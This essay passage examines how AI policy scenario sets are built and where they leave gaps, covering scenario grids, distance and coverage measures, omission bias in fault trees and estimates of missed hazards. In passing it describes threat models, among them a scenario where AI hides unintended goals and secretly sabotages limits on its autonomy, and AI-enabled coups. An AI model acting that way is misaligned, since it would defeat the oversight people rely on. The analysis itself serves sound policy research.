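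The consistency check removed 19 combinations, and the vote removed 8 more. The team also deliberately left out largely favourable futures, because it wanted scenarios that would stress-test government policies. Experts had judged that high global cooperation fits well with controlled access, safer AI and widespread use, but no scenario combines all four, and the highest cooperation score in any of the five scenarios is 3 out of 5. Leaving out favourable futures is reasonable for stress-testing, but anyone who took the five scenarios as the full range of possibilities would conclude that AI was bound to cause serious trouble.

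*Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under AI Development Scenarios*, by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, uses five factors. According to Convergence Analysis, four of them have three values each (the key inputs to AI, the speed of progress, AI capability and the number of developers). The fifth has six values and combines whether the developers are companies or states with whether they compete or cooperate. Together, the factors give 486 combinations. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for reasoning through combinations by hand at about four to six factors. Instead of assessing combinations, Hua and Belfield took one factor at a time and considered how each of its values would affect the enforcement of competition law, which reduced the task to 18 values.

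The cost is that they could miss effects that depend on two factors together. Convergence Analysis illustrates this with the arrival date of human-level AI and the difficulty of making it safe. With some invented scores for how well things turn out:

| | AI in 5 years | AI in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is easy | +10 | +6 |
| Safety is hard | −20 | −4 |
| Average | −5 | +1 |

Waiting 20 years is better if safety turns out to be hard, but if it turns out to be easy, the earlier date is better because people get the benefits sooner. Someone who looked at the date alone, rather than at the whole grid, would miss this and prefer to wait in both cases. For a consistency assessment, Hua and Belfield would have had to judge 126 pairs. Even if that had removed nine-tenths of the combinations, they would still have had to work out how competition law would fare in each of the nearly fifty that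 remained.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) combined the grid with much informal judgement. It started with 25 factors and kept nine that it considered reasonably independent. It set aside "upstream" factors that act mainly through the nine, such as a global economic crisis or a public backlash against AI, and "downstream" factors that mostly follow from the nine, such as job losses. Each of the nine had two values, which gave 512 combinations.

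CFG then ruled out pairs and triples of values that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policymakers. It published four of these rules as examples, which together would cut the 512 combinations to 210. It sorted the combinations left after all its exclusions into about ten groups, partly because more would have overwhelmed readers. It then changed some of the stories and added new endings in response to comments from a panel of 20 experts. CFG describes the result as a pragmatic blend and does not recommend it as a general method.

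### Exhaustive only within the grid

A full grid is exhaustive only relative to the factors and values that people chose before combining them. It can look complete because it contains every combination of those factors and values.

A missing value leaves some futures with no place in the grid. In the small example, models either belong to a few companies or can be downloaded by anyone. If a government nationalised its AI industry and kept the models for its army, none of the eight combinations would describe the result. The planners could add "other" to every factor, but this would bring back the residual class on a large scale. Adding "other" to each of Kilian and colleagues' 14 factors would increase the grid to 655 million combinations, about 98 per cent of which would contain at least one "other".

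A missing factor causes a different problem, which is that futures that may need different responses fall under the same combination in the grid. CFG's arms-race scenario originally ended in acute conflict between the United States and China, but some of its experts thought a long, tense stand-off was also possible. None of the nine factors covers whether rivalry turns into war, so both endings belong to the same combination, and CFG had to write them as separate scenarios by hand.

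The values of a factor may also overlap. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are not all mutually exclusive. Their competition factor lists monopolies and an arms race as separate values, but a country in an arms race could get its AI from a monopoly. For the arrival of advanced AI, they define one value as before 2040 and another as between 2035 and 2070, so AI that arrived in 2037 would fit both.

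*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) points out another limit: morphological analysis and cross-impact balance describe an end state but not the events that lead to it. A world may have no AI treaty because nobody proposed one, or because one collapsed after a country cheated. Both histories have the same place in the grid, but only the second includes cheating that inspectors could look for.

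Their program, Polyscene, searches through sequences of events instead. In one test, it started from relations between six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war in at least one scenario, including all three pairs that actually did so by the start of 2026. A random choice of five pairs would include all three only about 2 per cent of the time. But the wars had already begun when the researchers wrote the rules for what could happen, so the test is weaker than a real forecast. In a second test, on shipping through the Suez Canal, the program found the blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. Searching through sequences removes the restriction to end states, but the set of scenarios is still complete only relative to the events that someone wrote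 into the model.

### Deleting futures that could happen

Consistency judgements can remove futures that are surprising but possible, and a single mistake can remove many of them. Forbidding one pair of values deletes a quarter of the combinations in any grid of two-valued factors, or 128 of CFG's 512.

One of CFG's forbidden pairs combines an escalating AI race between the United States and China with AI that does not greatly speed up AI research. CFG reasons that governments would not give AI such priority unless it was improving that quickly. But states can race because of what they believe about each other. In the late 1950s, the United States expanded its missile programme partly to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that turned out not to exist.

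Another rule deletes a future that CFG may not have meant to delete. It excludes every combination in which one developer leads all others by at least a year, the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, and there is no international safety agreement. The first two conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is American, but both are true if a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone else. The rule therefore removes a future that American and European governments would surely want to consider.

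CFG excluded a third group because of its policy relevance rather than its consistency. It left out powerful downloadable models without large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more for policy. A government deciding whether to ban such models would need this excluded case to understand what it might lose.

Defenders of the method can reply that every small scenario set leaves things out, and that a grid at least makes the omissions visible. CFG wrote down its rules, so readers can find and dispute them, whereas a workshop that fails to imagine a Chinese front-runner leaves no record of the omission. Later steps can also add futures that the planners overlooked, as CFG's expert panel did with the stand-off. The 2024 UK report adds "wildcards", radical outcomes that the team considered possible but unlikely by 2030, such as countries becoming beholden to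 technology companies. GO-Science suggests that policymakers test their plans against these shocks.

This is a good reply when analysts publish their forbidden pairs and separate contradictions from guesses. They can safely delete the contradictions, but it is better to mark a pair that merely seems unlikely as doubtful, since a catastrophe may well come from a combination most people had thought unlikely.

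### Bringing forecasts back in

Planners often use scenarios because they distrust forecasts about AI, so it is a problem if the scenarios themselves depend on experts' estimates of what is likely. Convergence Analysis raises this problem with Kilian and colleagues' four scenarios, arguing that they can predict the future only as well as the expert forecasts behind them.

Kilian and colleagues wrote that they wanted to explore the range of plausible futures, not predict one. They also told respondents to treat the survey as a ranking exercise. Their answers fit that description to some extent, because they make little sense as probabilities. Respondents rated the arrival of advanced AI within 20 years at 42 per cent, in 20 to 40 years at 66 per cent and after more than 40 years at 43 per cent, which adds up to 151 per cent.

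But the ratings still served as forecasts. They helped determine which values went into which scenario, and the paper describes Emergence as less likely than the other three. The ratings also go out of date quickly. Kilian and colleagues first posted the paper on 6 November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the same people might have given quite different answers a year later.

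The objection is weaker against a plain consistency assessment. People who disagree about whether governments will ever sign an AI treaty can still agree that an enforced ban on downloads is incompatible with free downloads. Cross-impact scores fall in between. An expert can say how a treaty would affect AI progress without estimating the chance of a treaty, but this is still a prediction about cause and effect, and nobody has seen such a treaty in operation. CFG also makes a forecast when it rejects a pair as implausible, but it can only keep the pair or drop it. Assigning a probability of 5 per cent instead would have kept the arms race under consideration.

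## Finding gaps and overlaps in a small set of scenarios

A consistency assessment can leave thousands of combinations, and planners then keep four or five of them. They need to know how well those few represent the rest, and whether any two are redundant. Planners can read the scenarios and judge whether they seem different. If every scenario has scores on the same factors, planners can also measure the differences.

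The Government Office for Science published such scores in *AI Scenarios 2030*, the 2026 successor to the set it had picked from a grid of 32 combinations. Each of the five scenarios has a score from 1 to 5 on six factors:

| | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
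| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high distribution score means many companies and countries build leading AI systems, and models anyone can download are about as good as other models. High security means AI systems do what people intend and misuse is limited. High displacement means AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them.

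In Slow Burn, AI progress slows and organisations give AI little autonomy. In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but downloadable models catch up with closed ones, and criminals and hostile states exploit them. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay in charge of most tasks and allies agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but two American companies dominate and only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and conceals goals that its developers never intended.

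Six factors with five possible scores give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, or cells. The set occupies five of them.

### Distance between scenarios

The simplest measure of how far apart two scenarios are is the sum of the differences between their scores. If *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the two scores on factor *i*, then

*d*(*x*, *y*) = Σᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|.

For Slow Burn and Open Frontier this is 0 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9, out of a possible 24. The full set of distances is:

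| | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 9 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Open Frontier | | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Augmented Growth | | | 10 | 14 |
| Transformation Economy | | | | 8 |

Transformation Economy and Take-Off are the two closest scenarios. Their narratives share several sentences about jobs, so an employment ministry that tested a retraining scheme against both would largely be repeating the same test. A cybersecurity agency would learn more from using both, because security and capability account for five of the eight points separating them.

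In *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016) turned this kind of measure into a way of choosing scenarios. They wanted to avoid sets in which every scenario stays close to business as usual, and sets that mix cautious and extreme scenarios arbitrarily. Their method, Scenario Diversity Analysis, selects the scenarios that differ most from each other. They applied it to the storylines behind the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and found that the storylines could have been more diverse.

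Olaf Tietje published a distance-maximising method in 2005. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, point out that such methods may leave some factor values out of all the chosen scenarios. In the UK grid, the ten distances in the table add up to 116, and the maximum for five scenarios is 144. To reach 144, on each factor two scenarios must score 1 and two must score 5, so only the fifth can score anything else. Such a set would use at most 18 of the 30 available scores (five for each of six factors), compared with 24 in the actual set.

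Seeve and Vilkkumaa instead score each combination by how well all its pairs of values fit together, so one doubtful pair doesn't necessarily eliminate it, and keep the few thousand with the best scores. From these they pick the smallest group that includes every value of every factor, while keeping its least consistent member as consistent as possible. They used the method to build scenarios for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) describes a similar safeguard in testing self-driving cars, where some engineers divide each parameter into intervals and sample so that the tests cover the space evenly.

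Distances also depend on how people chose the factors. In 2023 the UK team treated job losses as part of adoption, and reviewers persuaded it to separate the two. Without job losses as a separate factor, Slow Burn and Open Frontier would be 7 points apart, the same as Transformation Economy and Take-Off. In *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques*, Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort (2015) look for sets that remain diverse despite uncertainty about how to frame the factors and which combinations stakeholders would consider different. They tried their software on regional scenarios for food security and environmental change, with the agricultural research partnership CGIAR.

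Abdelwahed and colleagues don't measure distances between stories. Their program treats two stories as different only if their outcomes differ, and keeps one story per outcome. Each of their 15 pairs of countries can be at war or at peace, which allows 32,768 patterns. The program found eight that five events could bring about. This method removes duplicates cleanly, but it counts a future with one extra border war as just as different from the original as one in which every country is fighting.

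### Distance to the nearest scenario

Scenarios can be far apart and still leave a large region empty. A second measure therefore starts from the cases that the set leaves out. For each possible case, it takes the distance to the nearest scenario, and the largest of these distances shows how badly the set can miss:

*r* = maxₓ minₛ *d*(*x*, *s*),

where *x* runs over all the cells and *s* over the scenarios.

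*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) uses this idea to thin out a large collection of test questions for AI models. The researchers represented each question's meaning as a list of numbers. They picked one question at random, then kept adding whichever was farthest from all those already chosen. They stopped when the next question was within 0.4 of one already chosen, a distance at which two questions usually share a topic. Among similar questions, they favoured those on which the models disagreed most.

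For the UK set, *r* is 12. One of the cells farthest from any scenario has scores of 5, 5, 3, 1, 5 and 5, and is 12 points from Open Frontier, Augmented Growth and Take-Off. In that cell, organisations barely adopt AI, but it still replaces large numbers of workers. The Government Office for Science notes that heavy displacement would require higher adoption, so planners can ignore this gap. The measure is more useful if they apply it only to combinations that have passed a consistency assessment.

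The second measure also favours bland scenarios. A single scenario that scored 3 on everything would also be within 12 points of every cell, so by this standard the five UK scenarios are no better than one average future. Two scenarios, one scoring 2 on capability and the other 4, with 3 on everything else, would reduce *r* to 11. The first measure favours extreme scenarios, so using either measure alone would produce a strange set.

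Neither measure accounts for which differences matter. If Take-Off's security score rose from 1 to 5 and nothing else changed, the new scenario would be only 4 points from the original, half the distance between the closest pair in the set. Yet the leading AI system secretly sabotages attempts to limit its autonomy in one scenario and does what people intend in the other.

### Pairs of values

The third measure comes from software testing. Suppose a shopping website must work with three browsers, three operating systems, three languages and three payment methods. That makes 81 configurations, but nine well-chosen tests can cover every pair of settings. Testers stop at pairs because many faults appear only when two particular settings are combined, and far fewer require three or more. Policies can fail in the same way. A safety agreement might survive either rapid AI progress or poor relations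 between the United States and China, but not both at once.

Applying this to the UK set is easier with the scores grouped as low (1 or 2), middle (3) and high (4 or 5). Any two factors then have nine possible pairs of values. There are 15 ways to choose two factors, which makes 135 pairs of values in all. Each scenario contains 15 of them, so five scenarios can cover at most 75, and fewer if any pairs repeat.

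Five scenarios can cover at most 73 of the 135 pairs of values. Each factor divides the five scenarios among three groups, so at least two of the ten pairs of scenarios must match on that factor. Six factors therefore produce at least 12 matches among ten pairs of scenarios, so some pairs of scenarios must match more than once, and each extra match repeats a pair of values. The UK set covers 62 pairs of values, which is 46 per cent of the total but 85 per cent of the maximum for five scenarios. Covering all 135 would take at least nine scenarios, since each scenario shows only one of the nine possible combinations for any two factors.

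The coverage is thinnest for distribution and displacement, where the set includes only three of the nine pairs:

| | Low displacement | Middle | High displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low distribution | – | – | Transformation Economy, Take-Off |
| Middle | Slow Burn, Augmented Growth | – | – |
| High distribution | – | Open Frontier | – |

Heavy job losses occur in only two of the scenarios, and in both a few American organisations control the best AI. If a finance ministry outside the US wanted to compensate workers by taxing AI profits, most of those profits would be abroad in either scenario. The ministry could not use the set to see what would happen if cheap downloadable models destroyed just as many jobs but left hardly any large profits to tax.

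All these figures use the scores in the headings of the narratives, three of which differ elsewhere in the publication. An annex gives Slow Burn a distribution score of 2 instead of 3. The written descriptions of the charts put Slow Burn's security at about 5 instead of 4, and Augmented Growth's cooperation at about 4 instead of 5. With all three changes, the smallest and largest distances are still 8 and 17, but Slow Burn and Augmented Growth are now as close as Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The number of pairs rises by one, to 63.

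### Why Take-Off is hard to learn from

Many of the 73 missing pairs hardly matter, but those that involve high capability do. Take-Off is the only scenario with a capability score above 3, and it also has the worst security in the set and ties for the worst cooperation score. If a policy works in the other four scenarios but fails in Take-Off, nobody can tell whether the cause is the AI's power, its hidden goals or the arms race.

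These explanations call for different responses. If hidden goals are the problem, a government should put its money into research on controlling AI systems. If the arms race is the problem, it should send diplomats. At the highest level of capability, the set covers only one corner of the relevant grid:

| Capability 5 | Low cooperation | High cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Low security | Take-Off | – |
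| High security | – | – |

The combinations in the empty corners may be possible. The Government Office for Science writes that highly capable AI could drive an arms race but could also mobilise cooperation. It makes a similar point about poor security, and in Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents lead countries to cooperate. None of the scenarios shows such cooperation with AI as powerful as in Take-Off.

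A planner who wants to know why a policy fails needs some scenarios that are nearly the same. Two variants of Take-Off would help, one with security raised to 5 and the other with cooperation raised to 5, because comparing each with the original would show the effect of a single change. An algorithm that maximised diversity would probably reject both variants, since together they would add only five new pairs of values and each would be just 4 points from Take-Off.

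Some formal methods select scenarios for more than diversity. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) describes how to select scenarios that span a wide range of futures and also show where proposed policies are vulnerable. *Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that optimises for plausibility and comprehensiveness as well as diversity. The vulnerability approach seems better suited to the gap around Take-Off, because it begins with the policies under consideration. But it relies on computer models that can show how a policy would perform in thousands of futures, and nobody has a trustworthy one for advanced AI.

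### What the 2026 revision changed

The gap around Take-Off is partly a result of the revision. The 2023 set from GO-Science had five factors and two scenarios with the top capability score:

| | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

For 2026, the team merged the two scenarios into Take-Off because both covered misalignment, according to the annex that lists the changes. The annex also shows that safety fell from 4 in Knife's Edge to 1 in Take-Off.

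The two scenarios hardly overlapped by their scores, which were 11 points apart out of a possible 20, the second-largest distance among the ten pairs in the set. The closest pairs, at 5 points apart, were Unpredictable Advanced AI with AI "Wild West", and Knife's Edge with AI Disrupts the Workforce, so an analyst with only the scores would have merged one of those pairs instead.

The team had reason to disagree with the scores, because both scenarios were about AI that people could no longer reliably evaluate, and none of the five factors covered this. Two scenarios can therefore be far apart by any of these measures and still have much the same story.

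But the merger left the 2026 set without highly capable AI that is fairly safe, which the 2023 set included. The 2023 set also included highly capable AI that anyone could download. The revision removed this scenario and cut the capability of the "Wild West" scenario from 3 to 1 when it became Open Frontier, so widely available models now appear only in a world where AI progress has slowed. A government deciding whether to restrict downloadable models would mostly worry about a world where AI progress has not slowed.

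The revision also closed some gaps. In the 2023 set, safety was poor in every scenario with open access and good in every scenario with restricted access, which suggested that openness alone determines safety. The new set avoids this because Take-Off has restricted access and poor security. Augmented Growth adds high cooperation, which the old set lacked. On the five factors that the two sets share, coverage rose from 38 to 42 of 90 pairs, and five scenarios could cover at most 50. The new set is slightly better by this count but worse for anyone mainly concerned about very powerful AI.

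### Whether this is a fair test

The Government Office for Science presents its scenarios as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, so it could reasonably object that it never promised full coverage. It also acknowledges a gap in the scenarios, which generally assume that more capable AI will be more widely adopted, although laws, costs or public distrust could keep adoption low.

It also encourages departments to write their own versions of the scenarios and suggests testing plans against unexpected shocks, both of which can extend the set. One example of a shock is universal support for safety standards across the industry. Applying this shock to Take-Off would partly fill the empty high-cooperation corner.

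This is a good answer to complaints about the 15,620 empty cells. It is less convincing for Take-Off, because a stress test is supposed to show why a policy fails. Telling readers that the future may combine elements of several scenarios does not help much either. If Take-Off's capability came with Augmented Growth's cooperation, readers would mainly need to know how each affected the other. Neither narrative covers that, and departments can use the shocks to fill the gap only if they have noticed it.

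### A set with one factor

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, presents four scenarios that differ only in the pace of AI progress, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Almost any pace falls into one of these classes or close to a boundary between two, so the set is nearly exhaustive within its scope. That scope is narrow, however, because it covers only how capable AI becomes, not who controls it, whether it is secure or whether countries cooperate.

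Hobbs and colleagues rate AI on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. From Progress Stalls to Progress Slows to Progress Continues, no rating falls and most rise. These three scenarios alone could not isolate the effect of one ability, so the paper adds two variants of each. Digital-Only AI, for example, matches Progress Continues except that vision, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence are each rated one point lower. If a policy on factory jobs worked in one and failed in the other, the difference would have to come from those three abilities. The UK set has no such comparison for security or cooperation.

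### When the range goes out of date

A set can also develop gaps over time, because the world may move past the futures at one end of its range. For the scenario Progress Stalls, Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 and assumed that progress would stop once AI could handle tasks twice as long as it could then. For software, this meant that in 2030 AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert four hours. By February 2026, when the paper came out, the best models were already succeeding half the time at 12-hour tasks, according to figures from the research organisation METR that the Government Office for Science cites. The scenario's figure for software was therefore already out of date, though progress in other abilities, such as robotics, could still stall.

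The UK set, published four months later, has no scenario in which progress stalls. Its lowest capability score stands for AI in 2030 that supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". This AI also struggles with long, open-ended tasks and does not learn continuously after release.

In programming, AI was already close to this low end when the set came out. An annex says that at the lowest level, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. The 12-hour tasks that AI could do in February 2026 are about a day and a half of work, and the Government Office for Science mentions early signs that AI could move on to tasks lasting weeks. It also warns that these figures are for one kind of task, with AI succeeding only some of the time, so they aren't evidence that AI can work as independently elsewhere.

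The limit on breakthroughs is harder to check. If AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics without people steering it, it has passed that limit in mathematics. But mathematics is a favourable case for AI because a computer can check a proof. The UK report expects AI to be strongest in such areas, but only the scenarios with a capability score of 3 include mathematics as an area where AI far outperforms experts. Solving the problem would also be weak evidence about open-ended work or learning after release, so those limits need separate tests.

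The low end of the scale could therefore be out of date well before 2030, at least for programming. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both depend on that low end. Dropping them would leave the three scenarios that the UK health department chose for its own exercise, and coverage would fall from 62 pairs to 36. The remaining scenarios would all score at least 4 on adoption and at most 3 on distribution. It would be better to keep Slow Burn and Open Frontier and rewrite their accounts of capability so that progress slows from a higher level. Their other scores could stay as they are.

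Distances and pair counts would not reveal the problem because they depend only on the scores, and Slow Burn's capability score is still 1 regardless of what has happened in AI since June.

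## Estimating what a list leaves out

Distances and pair counts can find gaps only inside an existing grid. A scenario that depends on a factor nobody thought of falls into the residual class, like the "anything else" row in the household's table of car faults. Planners would like to know how probable that class is and how many distinct scenarios it contains. People tend to underestimate its probability, and the standard method for estimating the number of scenarios tends to give too low an answer.

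### The car that would not start

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they first published in 1978. They showed college students a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start. The students imagined 100 trips delayed at least a minute by such a failure, and divided the delays among the branches of the tree. One group saw six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw the tree with three of the six named branches removed. In the instructions, the researchers warned every group that the named branches probably did not cover all the possibilities.

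| Average share of delays (%) | Full tree (93 students) | Three branches removed (29 students) | Other three removed (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| Correct figure for "all other" | – | 46.8 | 61.1 |

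The branches missing from the middle column had accounted for 39 delays in the full tree. All 39 should have moved to "all other", but only about 6 did. In the last column, about 15 of 53 moved. The students gave the rest to the branches they could still see.

A second study had the same result. In it, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start for any reason. A short list can therefore lower people's estimate of the total risk, as well as the share they give to "other".

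Slovic and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Those with the shortened tree gave "all other" 21.5 per cent, when the correct figure was 44.1. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as laypeople. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40 per cent of the missing probability to "all other", compared with 16 per cent for students with the same tree. Only 29 mechanics took part, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

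### Why "other" comes out too small

Slovic and colleagues explain the result by availability. People judge a cause likely if it comes to mind easily, and the branches shown on the page come to mind more easily than those left out. The students may instead have trusted the tree, assuming that whoever drew it had included everything important. Or the categories may have been ambiguous, so that someone who remembered vandals cutting a battery cable could count it under "battery" once the mischief branch was removed.

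Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the cover story was, and separately observed how people came up with causes and sorted them into categories. Availability was a broad source of error, and ambiguity that a tree's designers could not remove added to the error. Credibility explained none of the effect. Warning readers that a scenario set is incomplete, as the Government Office for Science does, may therefore do little to correct their estimates.

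*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* proposes that people start by giving every category an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have forgotten a possibility. In five studies, estimates depended on how the researchers divided the possibilities. The effect was smaller among people who knew the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

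However, the pull towards equal shares cannot fully explain the car experiment. In a tree with four branches, each branch starts at 25 per cent. Someone who adjusted too little from 25 towards 46.8 would stop between the two, but the students' average was 14. The same pull may have distorted the full tree's figures too, but even if the students had given every branch an equal share, the gap would have been only 32 points (four-sevenths minus a quarter). The actual gaps were 33 and 38, so at least some students must have failed to think of the missing causes.

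### Twenty per cent for everything else

AI researchers once attempted much the same task. In August 2020, the organisers of a survey wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The organisers asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among "other scenarios" and five named ones:

- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
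- Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- Developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI in some other way.

The median for each named scenario was between 10 and 12.5 per cent. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20 per cent. Some respondents described the other scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up. Respondents' median confidence in their figures was low, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

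The organisers defined the scenarios in ways that removed some overlaps. Misuse, for example, excluded wars that would not have happened without AI. But a hostile AI system that tricked leaders into a war, like the lying adviser described earlier, would still fit two scenarios. The organisers acknowledged several limitations in the design and said they would do many things differently another time.

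If the respondents were like the mechanics, who gave "all other" about half the probability it should have had, the correct figure would be about 40 per cent instead of 20. The analogy is loose because the mechanics had seen thousands of broken cars and nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. The number of options may also have influenced the answers. With six options, an equal share is 16.7 per cent, and the average for every named scenario was between 15 and 18. Few individuals split the probability evenly, since 96 per cent of them gave at least one scenario 10 per cent or less, but their disagreements largely cancelled out in the averages. The survey is good evidence that researchers in 2020 thought the published scenarios were incomplete, but its 20 per cent figure is a poor guide to how much they left out.

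### One framework against seventy-four

Planners can shrink the residual class by reading other people's lists. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) combines 74 published taxonomies and frameworks into a database of 1,725 risks and sorts them into 24 subdomains, which range from unfair discrimination to weapons and the loss of human agency.

The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains. The broadest covers 20 and the narrowest only one. Just 7 per cent of the frameworks include risks from AI systems interacting with each other, such as collusion or cascading failures. A planner who picked five of the 74 frameworks at random would have about a 70 per cent chance of finding no mention of these risks.

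Many of the documents deal only with language models or another particular kind of AI, so a narrow framework is not necessarily a bad one. The count also gives every subdomain equal weight, so including toxic content raises a framework's count as much as including weapons of mass destruction. For a set of catastrophe scenarios, a better test would count only the subdomains that could lead to catastrophe.

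The more serious limitation is that the 24 subdomains come largely from the frameworks themselves. If all 74 frameworks omit a kind of risk, it is missing from the 24 subdomains too. A third is therefore a generous estimate of how much the average framework covers.

### Two scenarios that arrived later

Some omissions become clear when someone later describes a scenario that a set should have contained. In 2025, researchers described two such scenarios at length. In gradual disempowerment, people slowly hand over work and decisions to AI. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group takes over a state by using AI in place of the soldiers and officials who might have refused to cooperate.

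Four of the earlier sets can be checked for both:

| Set | Gradual disempowerment | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of researchers, 2020 | Partly: easy-to-measure goals cost people influence | Only as an unnamed form of misuse |
| Kilian and colleagues, 2022 | Partly: institutions cannot adapt fast enough | Partly: a few technology giants gain power |
| Critch and Russell, 2023 | Fits harms that no unified group created | Fits harms that someone intended |
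| GO-Science, 2024 | Partly: people cannot reliably evaluate advanced AI | Partly: countries become beholden to technology companies |

The sets cover gradual disempowerment fairly well, especially the 2020 survey, which described a permanent loss of influence without a sudden takeover. They cover coups less well. Each set has a class or story that comes close, but none treats the seizure of a state as a separate scenario. An official who read only the word "misuse" might well have paid for defences against pathogens and cyberattacks, but preventing a coup takes different measures, such as rules on who can command military AI systems.

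A broad label can still hide this gap. Slattery and colleagues include a subdomain for the centralisation of power, but their short description of it covers unequal benefits and growing inequality, not the overthrow of a government.

Hindsight makes this test too lenient, because anyone who knows the later scenario can usually fit it into an old class. The test also detects only omissions that somebody has since noticed.

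### Counting what two teams both missed

Ecologists estimate how many animals they have not seen with a method called capture-recapture, which also works for lists. They catch some of the fish in a lake, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If the second batch contains half of the marked fish, it probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

Suppose one team lists 40 AI hazards, another team lists 30, and 20 hazards appear on both lists. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so its own 30 should be about half of the total. The estimated total is 60, which means that both teams missed about 10. In general, if the teams list *n*₁ and *n*₂ hazards and share *m* of them, the estimate is

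*N̂* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

This assumes that a hazard one team has found is no easier than any other for the second team to find. Teams of AI researchers are unlikely to meet this condition, because they read the same literature. Suppose there are really 100 hazards, and the literature discusses only 40 of them:

| | In the literature | Not in the literature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards that exist | 40 | 60 | 100 |
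| First team finds | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Second team finds | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Both find, on average | 19.2 | 0.8 | 20 |

The teams' lists are the same lengths as before and overlap by the same amount, so the estimate is still 60. But now the teams have missed 50 hazards, not 10. Most of the overlap comes from the literature, which makes the second team look much more thorough than it is.

The size of the error depends on how closely the teams' strengths match. Let *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* be the chances that the first and second teams find hazard *i*, with averages *p̄* and *q̄*. If *N* is the true number of hazards, the estimate comes out at about

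*N* × *p̄q̄* / (*p̄q̄* + cov(*p*, *q*)).

The covariance, cov(*p*, *q*), is positive when hazards that are easy for one team to find are also easy for the other. In the table, *p̄* is 0.4, *q̄* is 0.3 and the covariance is 0.08, so the estimate is 100 × 0.12 / 0.20 = 60. Two teams that brainstormed with similar language models could have the same problem even if they read none of the same papers.

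The estimate can also be too high. If engineers looked only for technical faults and political scientists only for political ones, their lists might share just 5 hazards, and the estimate would rise to 240.

Someone also has to decide which entries match. Slattery and colleagues point out that people use one name for different risks and different names for the same risk. "Privacy" can mean that a model leaks personal data from its training, or that a government spies on its citizens. A strict judge who found 15 matches between the two lists would get an estimate of 80, while a lenient judge who found 25 would get 48.

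Published frameworks suit this method especially poorly because they are hardly independent. Slattery and colleagues found 13 of their first 43 documents by following citations to and from other documents. When teams have read similar material, the estimate is best treated as a minimum. An estimate of ten missing hazards would be a reason to keep searching, but an estimate of zero would be only weak evidence that the list is complete.

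### Searching by feature

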